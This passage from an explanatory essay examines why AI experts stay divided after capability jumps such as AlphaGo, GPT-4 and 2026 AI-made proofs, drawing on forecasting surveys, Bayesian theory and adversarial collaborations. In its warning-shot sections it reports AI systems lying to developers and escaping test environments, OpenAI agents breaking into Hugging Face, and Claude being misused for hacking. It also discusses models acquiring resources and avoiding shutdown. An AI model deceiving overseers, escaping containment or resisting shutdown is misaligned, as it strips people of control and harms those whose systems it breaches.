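The surveys are therefore good evidence that the typical forecast moved much earlier around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that researchers still disagreed widely. They cannot show which event caused the change or how many individual researchers changed their minds.

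### Forecasters with a track record

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, compares them with "superforecasters", most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In 2022 the Institute ran a tournament on the risk of human extinction, in which superforecasters and AI specialists made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The gap remained after months of discussion and after a later structured debate between worried and sceptical forecasters.

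Estimates of very small probabilities are also unusually sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a related experiment by the tournament's organisers, in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. Specialists may be less suggestible, but a precise figure like 0.38% still deserves some suspicion.

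Some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers by 2025, and both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

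People with very different AGI timelines often make similar predictions for the next year, so a year of results may do little to show whose timeline is right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results gave neither group much reason to concede.

### The same people, nine months apart

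Since June 2025 the Institute has also regularly surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who estimated, in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. On their scale, level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture.

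| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters' average | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The gap between the groups roughly halved. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely also rose, from 38% to 53%. This is the clearest sign of convergence in any of these surveys, though it concerns how much AI will matter, not how dangerous it will be.

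Participants still reacted differently to the same nine months of news. Fifteen percent raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

### When will experts agree that AGI exists?

The 2026 update is best known for its median AGI dates, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

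The dates are also conditional on the milestone happening. The median expert saw an 80% chance of it before 2100, and the median date if it does happen is 2050. An expert who gave the median answer to every question would therefore put the chance by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

The panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when it would first exist. A system could meet the definition years before most experts accepted that it had. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after critics objected that it had blurred this distinction. The median expert apparently expects the panel to agree that AGI exists in about 25 years.

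The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that year's most famous mathematical proofs. In November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast with much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline among them, and even he gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

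They changed their forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Automating AI research is a narrower milestone than the panel's, so both forecasts could be right, but only if AI takes decades to spread from AI research to other office work or experts take decades to agree that it has.

Some forecasters have also changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks named individuals, who mostly shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in early 2026. How their forecasts changed after a single jump in AI capability would have been a poor predictor of where they stood two years later.

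## Why the same result leaves experts apart

After each of the five jumps, experts agreed about what the system had done much more readily than about what it meant.

| | Did it happen? | Does it measure what it seems to? | What does it show about general AI? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Agreed | Mostly agreed, with some argument about the role of hardware | Divided; Yudkowsky and Hanson ended further apart | Divided |
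| GPT-3 | Agreed on the scores, divided on whether they were a jump | Divided | Divided | Divided |
| AlphaFold 2 | Agreed | Agreed for single proteins | Hardly discussed | Hardly discussed, apart from research funding |
| GPT-4 | Agreed on the scores | Divided; people on both sides distrusted the exams | Divided, more than before | Many wanted openness and some regulation; divided on a pause |
| The 2026 proofs | Agreed on the Riemann proof; many October papers still unchecked | Agreed that the theorem is true, divided on how much was the AI's work | Divided | Divided |

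Experts did not come to agree about how to reach general AI in any of the cases. AlphaFold 2 produced the most agreement on the other questions, but hardly anyone asked what it showed about how to reach general AI.

### What the agreements had in common

Four conditions seem to have helped experts agree: the test existed beforehand, outsiders could check the result, the experts could use the system themselves, and the claim was narrow. Each condition has an exception.

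Go already had clear rules for who wins, the protein contest had run since 1994, and Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that it was solved. The bar exam also existed long before GPT-4 took it, but it was designed for people, while the protein contest was designed for computer programs, and experts still disagreed about what GPT-4's score meant.

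Outside checking settled whether the Riemann proof was correct in about a day, even though nobody had read all of it. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Checking did much less to settle the disagreement about GPT-3, because better evidence about how often the model failed could not show whether it understood anything.

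Specialists accepted AlphaFold 2's result while DeepMind was still keeping the program private, because they trusted the contest. Open access, which looked like the obvious way to settle the arguments about GPT-3, matters most when there is no trusted test and each critic has to invent one.

Experts also agreed more easily on narrow claims. Specialists accepted that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of single proteins, but argued about whether it had "solved" protein folding. Even when a claim is narrow, people may still argue about something else. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning what method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one, and that OpenAI denied this. A very broad claim can also attract agreement if it is vague enough, as the one-sentence statement on extinction did in 2023.

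Five famous cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. The conditions all help people find out what a system can do. But there is no trusted test of how close a system is to AGI, so each expert has to judge what a result implies about that.

### Two experts and one result

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, shows how such judgements can lead two careful people to disagree. It uses odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4. The rule multiplies the odds of a belief by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

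Suppose an AI system does something nobody expected for another decade. Two experts, Ana and Ben, consider two explanations: general methods are advancing fast, or this task was easier than people thought. Before the result, both gave the first explanation a 20% chance.

Ana thinks an easy solution would probably have turned up earlier, because many capable people had already looked for a shortcut to this task. She considers the result five times as likely if general methods are advancing fast as if they aren't, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%. Ben has seen specialised tricks solve many supposedly hard tasks, so he considers the result only 1.25 times as likely. His odds rise from 1:4 to 1.25:4, a probability of about 24%.

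Ana and Ben started with the same belief, saw the same result and applied the rule correctly. Both now take fast progress more seriously, and a survey would show that shift. But their estimates ended up 32 percentage points apart.

In the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo*, one commenter thought the result was a big deal for Go but not for AGI, because neural networks were already known to do well at this type of problem. Another concluded that a network could now learn to beat people at any well-specified task, given enough training data. They disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo would be if general AI were still far away. The Riemann proof divided people similarly. Yates compared it to AlphaGo's famous 37th move, while Marcus stressed Alpöge's part in it.

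More results should eventually bring Ana's and Ben's estimates back together. The table assumes that each new surprise is independent evidence and that each of them keeps using the same likelihood ratio.

| Surprising results so far | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 56% | 24% | 32 |
| 3 | 97% | 33% | 64 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 70% | 30 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 96% | 4 |

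The gap doubles before it closes, and after five results it is still 57 points. Real AI results would close it more slowly, because they are not independent. GPT-4 was built in much the same way as GPT-3, so someone who had already taken GPT-3 into account should learn less from GPT-4 than from a success with an unrelated method.

### When endless evidence is not enough

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events are impossible and keep seeing the same evidence, they will eventually make the same predictions about what they will see next. But if one of them gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it, since zero times anything is zero. This may matter in practice, because a quarter of the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome from AI a 0% chance. Some of them probably meant only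 "very unlikely", but anyone who meant it literally could never change their mind by Bayes' rule.

The theorem is about predicting further evidence, and people who make the same predictions can still explain the evidence differently. Ana and Ben could come to agree that AI passes 70% of famous tests within five years of their release, and so make the same forecast about the next test. They could still disagree about whether AI passes these tests because it is becoming general or because the tests are poor.

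*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examined when this kind of disagreement lasts. Earlier work had assumed that people know how often each kind of result would occur under each explanation. The paper allowed for some doubt about this.

One of their examples is a university president deciding whether to promote a researcher from an unfamiliar department. The department head tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt the department head's claim. In another example, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere in the country, they suspect their instruments. Similarly, someone who sees an AI system pass exam after exam can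 reasonably begin to doubt the exams.

Once people have such doubts, even an endless series of results may not bring them to agreement. Ana and Ben would learn exactly how often AI passes famous tests, but that rate counts as a single piece of evidence, however many tests it comes from. If Ana thinks a 70% rate is five times as likely when general methods are advancing fast as when they are not, and Ben thinks it is 1.25 times as likely, they end up at 56% and 24%, just as they did after one result.

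Acemoglu and colleagues proved that any doubt, however small, can take a form that leaves two people in substantial disagreement for ever. Each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. In one standard set of examples, disagreement lasts if the two people consider extreme rates of success fairly plausible, but fades if their expectations follow a bell curve, which makes extremes very unlikely. Two people can also agree closely for a long time, then diverge as they begin to draw on finer details of the evidence.

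This shows that perfect reasoners could disagree forever, but AI experts may not reason perfectly. Bullock applied similar models to political partisans and concluded that disagreement is never clear evidence of bias. Disagreement also doesn't show that bias is absent.

Experts can disagree about the same result without contradicting a theorem by Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people who start with identical beliefs must end with identical probabilities once those probabilities are common knowledge among them. Ana and Ben didn't start with identical beliefs, because they differed about how to read evidence. AI researchers are also far from having common knowledge of one another's forecasts, since surveys show that they misjudge what their colleagues think.

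### Easy tasks fall first

Whether Ana's or Ben's likelihood ratio is more sensible depends partly on how people came to notice the task. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the first impressive feats tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, and this follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose experts expect AI to take 20 years to meet each of ten challenges. The challenges actually take 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38 years, an average of 20, so the experts are exactly right on average. But AI meets the first challenge after two years, 18 years early. Newspapers report a shock and the forecasters look foolish, but nobody reports that the other nine challenges will take 22 years on average, slightly longer than the experts expected.

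Famous challenges may also suit machines unusually well. A commenter in the *AlphaGo* discussion suggested that board games fascinate people because they are so unlike everyday thinking. If so, people's best-known tests of intelligence draw on a kind of thinking in which computers have an advantage.

These are good reasons to learn less from a single surprise than seems warranted. But if the explanation is right, challenges solved early should be balanced by others solved late. If six of the ten were solved in the first five years, the experts would have been wrong about AI in general, not just unlucky with one task.

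The fairest check uses a list of questions written before the results and counts failures as well as successes. Most forecasters have underestimated AI on such lists, so the easy-task explanation cannot account for all the surprises. It still applies to the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, because a large number of solved problems is weak evidence that a method is general unless people also know how many it failed to solve.

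The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss in this way, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because it was famous long before any AI could attempt it. But Alpöge chose it when he saw a promising approach, so the proof does not show that AI could solve an equally famous problem picked at random.

### When is it fair to move the standard?

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, which AI researchers call the AI effect. Chess was a leading example of human reasoning until Deep Blue showed how well fast calculation could play it, and AlphaGo is now ordinary course material.

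Sceptics are sometimes right to change their tests after an AI system passes them, though those who expect rapid progress often complain that this is moving the goalposts. People valued chess as a test because they assumed that anything able to play it well would be able to do much else. Deep Blue could do nothing else, so the assumption was wrong and there was no good reason to keep using the test. GPT-4's bar exam score similarly showed that passing the exam is weaker evidence of other abilities than people had assumed.

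A new standard is more convincing if its supporters explain what the old one failed to measure and announce the new one before anyone meets it. Brundage did both in 2016, when he asked for a Go program that learned through self-play alone and said what he would conclude from it. An objection that first appears after a success deserves more suspicion, though it may still be correct. Marcus raised Alpöge's guidance after the Riemann proof, but that guidance did happen, and it matters for judging how much AI can do alone.

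A fixed standard can be just as uninformative. Jean-Christophe Baillie demanded robotics, so he treated every game-playing result as equally likely whether his belief was true or false (a Bayesian likelihood ratio of one), and none of them could change his belief.

Enthusiasts can adjust their standards too. If they count any impressive ability as a "spark" of AGI and no failure as evidence against it, they would find it as hard to recognise a lack of progress as a determined sceptic finds it to recognise progress.

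### Interests and generations

Some experts have money or reputation at stake. AI companies benefit when people think their systems are powerful, critics gain an audience by playing them down, and safety researchers may raise funds more easily when the public is worried. But one can find a motive for almost any opinion, so motives explain less of the disagreement than they seem to.

Experts' interests do not seem to account for most of their disagreement. Several of the people who most clearly changed their minds, including Hinton, Bengio and the protein specialists, did so against their own interests. Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys also differed little between researchers in industry and those elsewhere. Interests probably do affect what people emphasise in public more than these surveys can show.

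Another explanation is that leading scientists rarely change their minds and a field moves on when they die. The physicist Max Planck held this view, and *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of it in the life sciences. The study identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared their narrow fields with similar fields whose leading scientists had survived.

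After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field and other scientists published more. Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the study. To their surprise, the new work came mainly from outsiders rather than from the star's rivals within the field. It drew on different earlier research and was especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

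The study measures who publishes, not what scientists believe, so it doesn't show that anyone had been refusing to accept the evidence. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier research found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They warn against applying their result to fields organised differently.

There is little evidence so far that generational change brings AI experts to agreement. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun belong to roughly the same generation, but only Hinton and Bengio became alarmed. Seniority also made no clear difference to forecasts in the 2016 survey. Even if generational change eventually produces agreement, it takes decades, and many of the disputed forecasts cover shorter periods.

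### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree because they read evidence differently, they might make progress by discussing those readings directly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release. The researchers recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The worried participants were mostly safety researchers or other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

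The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and wrote forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

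This is less movement than many such projects report. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that the answer was complicated. But those scholars could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

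When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The groups also used the same form of argument. Sceptics said that extinction would require many unlikely things to go wrong, while worried participants said that survival would require many unlikely things to go right. Each argument holds if its premises are true, so the choice between them depends on which outcome a person expects by default.

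The groups agreed more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in almost all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But they disagreed about speed. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

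More general differences lay behind these dates. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent ones, such as humans, arrived. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise traces the dispute about existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect rather than different moral values.

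How a bad outcome is defined explains only part of the gap between the worried and sceptical groups. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, objected to its emphasis on extinction. The reader largely agreed with the worried group but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than some extremely bad outcome. Even when participants were asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median worried participant gave a probability of 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

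### What would have changed their minds?

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come if the testers didn't find these abilities and the worried person became slightly less worried. If they did, this pair's gap would grow to about 30 points, because the worried person would become much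 more worried.

The effects are so small partly for a mathematical reason. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People who thought they would probably be persuaded by 2030 ought to change their estimates now. So when experts disagree widely, both sides tend to think any one event is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

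Both groups said they would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Sceptics chose a question about superforecasters, and worried participants chose one about leading safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people assume that peers they trust would have good reasons for changing their minds. That is sensible for each individual, but it could make the group slower to change, because if everyone waits for the others, no one has a new opinion to learn from.

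One of the shorter questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's list of 1900, or a Millennium Prize Problem. This jump happened in 2026, after the median sceptic had given it a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | If AI solved such a problem | If it did not |
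|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 20% | 24% |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Both groups thus expected their views on risk to change very little if AI proved a great theorem. By the researchers' measure, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities, it would leave a typical pair slightly further apart. The sceptics said that seeing an AI do something dangerous would change their views more. The participants spent only about ten minutes on the question, and people may misjudge how they will feel when something astonishing happens. There were also only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the figures are a poor guide to the whole field, but they are rare evidence of what experts expected before a jump.

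## Whether a warning shot would do better

All five capability jumps showed what AI could do. An expert could admire AlphaGo or AlphaFold and still believe that engineers would keep such systems under control, because neither system had hurt anyone or acted against its makers' wishes. A warning shot, such as an AI system breaking out of a test and attacking another company's computers, would also be evidence about whether people can control AI.

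The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 gave some idea of how they would respond to a severe warning shot. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to imagine "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Participants answered one version of the question in about ten minutes and another in about an hour. The table gives their median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

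| | Worried participants | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the events happen (ten-minute forecast) | 37% | 0.3% | 37 |
| If the events happen (one-hour forecast) | 17% | 1.3% | 16 |
| If they do not happen (either forecast) | 23% | 0.1% | 23 |

The killings would drive the two groups further apart in the quick forecasts and bring them closer in the longer ones, though the median worried participant in the longer forecasts would still put the risk 13 times as high as the median sceptic. The exact figures mean little with so few participants, but neither set of forecasts suggests that even mass deaths would produce consensus.

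### Why a coalition might be enough

A warning shot could still be useful without consensus. Governments find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that exists only in forecasts. After a visible failure, a politician can propose the same rules as a response to something that has happened. The rules can then win enough votes without every expert agreeing, because a legislator who fears hackers and one who fears extinction can both vote for a law that makes companies test their models.

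When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, an American admiral dismissed it as a lump of iron that almost anyone could have launched, but the American public was frightened. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had roughly tripled. But the shock made the country speed up, and a frightening AI event could do the same if people decide that the real danger is a rival country getting ahead.

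Partial failures may also be more likely than early writers on AI risk expected. Those writers worried that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. But companies now replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might gain little by waiting and make a clumsy attempt instead. Models are also much better at some things than others, so one could start a plan it couldn't finish.

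### COVID-19 and risky research

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that alarming events may come but advise against waiting for them. AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape from test environments, which some people around 2010 thought would surely make the world take notice. Yudkowsky and Soares call the response a collective shrug, partly because each incident happened in the least worrying way possible. The tests were contrived, the behaviour was rare, and the model might have been playing a role. They expect that by the time a model tries harder, such behaviour will be old news.

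They also argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a careless mistake that gave people time to stop it. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

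Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a leak. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side, but they argue that even a remote chance that such research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, especially as few researchers do them. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing across most of the world, and the subject had become more political, which may have made the research harder to restrict.

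COVID-19 is good evidence that a disaster alone does not bring about the obvious precaution. It is weaker evidence about an AI disaster with a known cause, because the dispute over the virus's origin gave people a reason to do nothing. But Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. So a shock can lead to drastic action if powerful people have a plan ready.

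Their claim that experts will never agree on what any single observation means already looks too strong. The reason they gave was that AI developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence. Developers do have that incentive, but in 2026 several of the most senior ones publicly did the opposite.

### Eight tests and a cyberattack

In 2026, writers who share these doubts proposed eight tests for whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. The table applies them to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down a power grid, a water supply or something equally important.

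| Test | What it asks | A cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Will it happen? | Plausible. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and AI agents can now do much of a hacker's work |
| Timeliness | Will it come early enough to act on? | Plausible, since today's AI is already good enough to help |
| Force | Will people feel it? | Yes, if a service they depend on stops |
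| Suddenness | Will there be one clear moment? | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse gradually |
| Surprise | Will it go beyond what people expected? | Doubtful, because experts and films have predicted it for years |
| Attribution | Will people see that AI was involved? | Fairly likely. The speed of an attack can give AI away |
| Backlash | Will people turn against further AI development? | Doubtful, because they may want AI for defence |
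| Available response | Is a suitable policy ready? | Depends on preparation, not on the attack |

The cyberattacks that frighten the public most may not be the ones from which experts learn most about what attackers can do. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, to ransom. The company shut down its pipeline even though the criminals had never reached the controls, and drivers in the south-eastern states queued to panic-buy petrol. The attacks on Ukraine's grid were technically more sophisticated, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the security field remember them.

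Backlash is probably the hardest test for a warning shot to pass. In 2025 attackers used Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. Anthropic argued afterwards that the abilities the attackers had misused also made Claude crucial for defence. If a hostile state were behind an attack, people would probably blame that state and might want their own country to build stronger AI.

The test for backlash also assumes a view of what should be done. Its authors want to stop the development of more capable AI, so they count public demand for better AI defences as a failure. An expert who thinks such defences are the right response would call that a success. Two experts could therefore agree on who carried out an attack and how AI helped, and still disagree about whether the warning had worked.

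The writers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. A long list of tests makes success look unlikely. If the tests were independent, an event with an 80% chance of passing each of the first seven would have only a 21% chance of passing them all. But the tests are not independent, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. For example, a terrible enough attack would alarm people even if they had been expecting it.

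### Why experts thought a warning would mean more danger

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for events that would change people's estimates of the risk from AI. Participants first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then estimated it again assuming that a particular event had happened.

One of these events was a warning shot in which AI systems deprived many people of basic freedoms by 2030. An event would qualify, for example, if AI kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election, or restricted the movement of more than 3% of its residents for at least three months. Experts who were worried about AI thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely, on average, if this happened. Multiplying the whole expert group's average estimate of 17% by 1.9 gives a risk of about 32%.

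This average comes from only five experts, so one person's answer could change it a lot. That happened with the study's eight superforecasters. On average, they thought the event would make extinction 13 times as likely, but almost all of that increase came from one person, whose estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Three of the others would not change their estimates, and one would become less worried.

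A warning shot can be a sign of danger and still reduce the danger, so the experts did not necessarily expect one to do no good or to make matters worse. Suppose there are 200 equally likely futures, and AI is hard to control in half of them and fairly easy to control in the rest. Suppose also that warning shots are more common where AI is hard to control, and that wherever one happens, people respond well and the risk falls.

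| | Futures with a warning shot | Of these, end in disaster | Futures without one | Of these, end in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| AI is easier to control | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All futures | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

In this example, a warning shot lowers the risk in both kinds of future. Someone who learns only that a warning shot has happened should still become more worried, because they are probably in a future where AI is hard to control. Similarly, calling an ambulance improves a person's chances of survival, but people who need ambulances die more often than other people.

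Rosenberg and colleagues asked similar questions in their own study and found that most participants seemed to be estimating what an event would reveal about the world, not what it would cause. In their example, a forecaster who learns that the United States has passed new AI regulations might become more worried without thinking the rules harmful, because it might have taken an alarming development to get them passed.

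The five experts may have reasoned in the same way, though we can't tell from their numbers. They may also have expected people to respond badly to this particular kind of event. In the 2023 debate, the worried participants put the risk lower in their one-hour forecasts if AI had killed many people than if it had not. Members of the research team later said this was mostly because a warning could push governments and companies to act.

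### September 2026

In late summer 2026, a major capability jump and a real safety failure came within weeks of each other. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI paused some of its work on its most advanced models.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with large gains in science, programming and cybersecurity. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI pursue its makers' aims) well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. On 8 September the company announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

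The same day, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called their safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said his colleagues saw the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would otherwise move faster. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

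Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

There is little sign that Coxon or Hubinger had just become more worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and others had been giving similar odds for years. But millions of people now knew what these researchers believed, and each could see that the others knew it too. September 2026 therefore came closer to Yudkowsky's fire alarm than any of the five capability jumps had. People still argued about what it meant. Some thought Hubinger had made a terrible public relations mistake, while others suspected him of using fear to market Anthropic, which was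 weeks from selling shares to the public.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a post by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026). The rules would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, and would require common tests, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds that the company wanted every model to pass an alignment test before release.

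Lehane justified this call for national rules by saying that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that voluntary promises were no longer enough. Some coverage tied the call to a phrase from the post, "the recent jump in capabilities", but he used that phrase to explain why OpenAI now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also linked the call to the company's rogue agents.

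The remark about California is still one of the clearest cases of an organisation saying that a capability jump changed its mind about what should be done. But the jump cannot explain everything, because OpenAI was already moving in this direction. It had published a plan for national rules in June, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), and had asked California in August to add requirements to the state's AI safety law (Fortune, 2026).

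Others were unmoved, for different reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the AI industry, did not trust OpenAI's change of heart, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. Lehane's post says OpenAI supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Yann LeCun still thought a catastrophe unlikely. The industry analyst Stephanie Walter doubted that anyone could predict whether AI would threaten humanity within ten years, though she did not want to dismiss the researchers who feared it.

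They could all accept that the agents had broken into Hugging Face and that Astra was a much stronger model. The breach showed that OpenAI could lose control of its agents for a time, but it could not show whether a more capable system would be harder to contain or whether engineers would fix the problem first.

### From September to December

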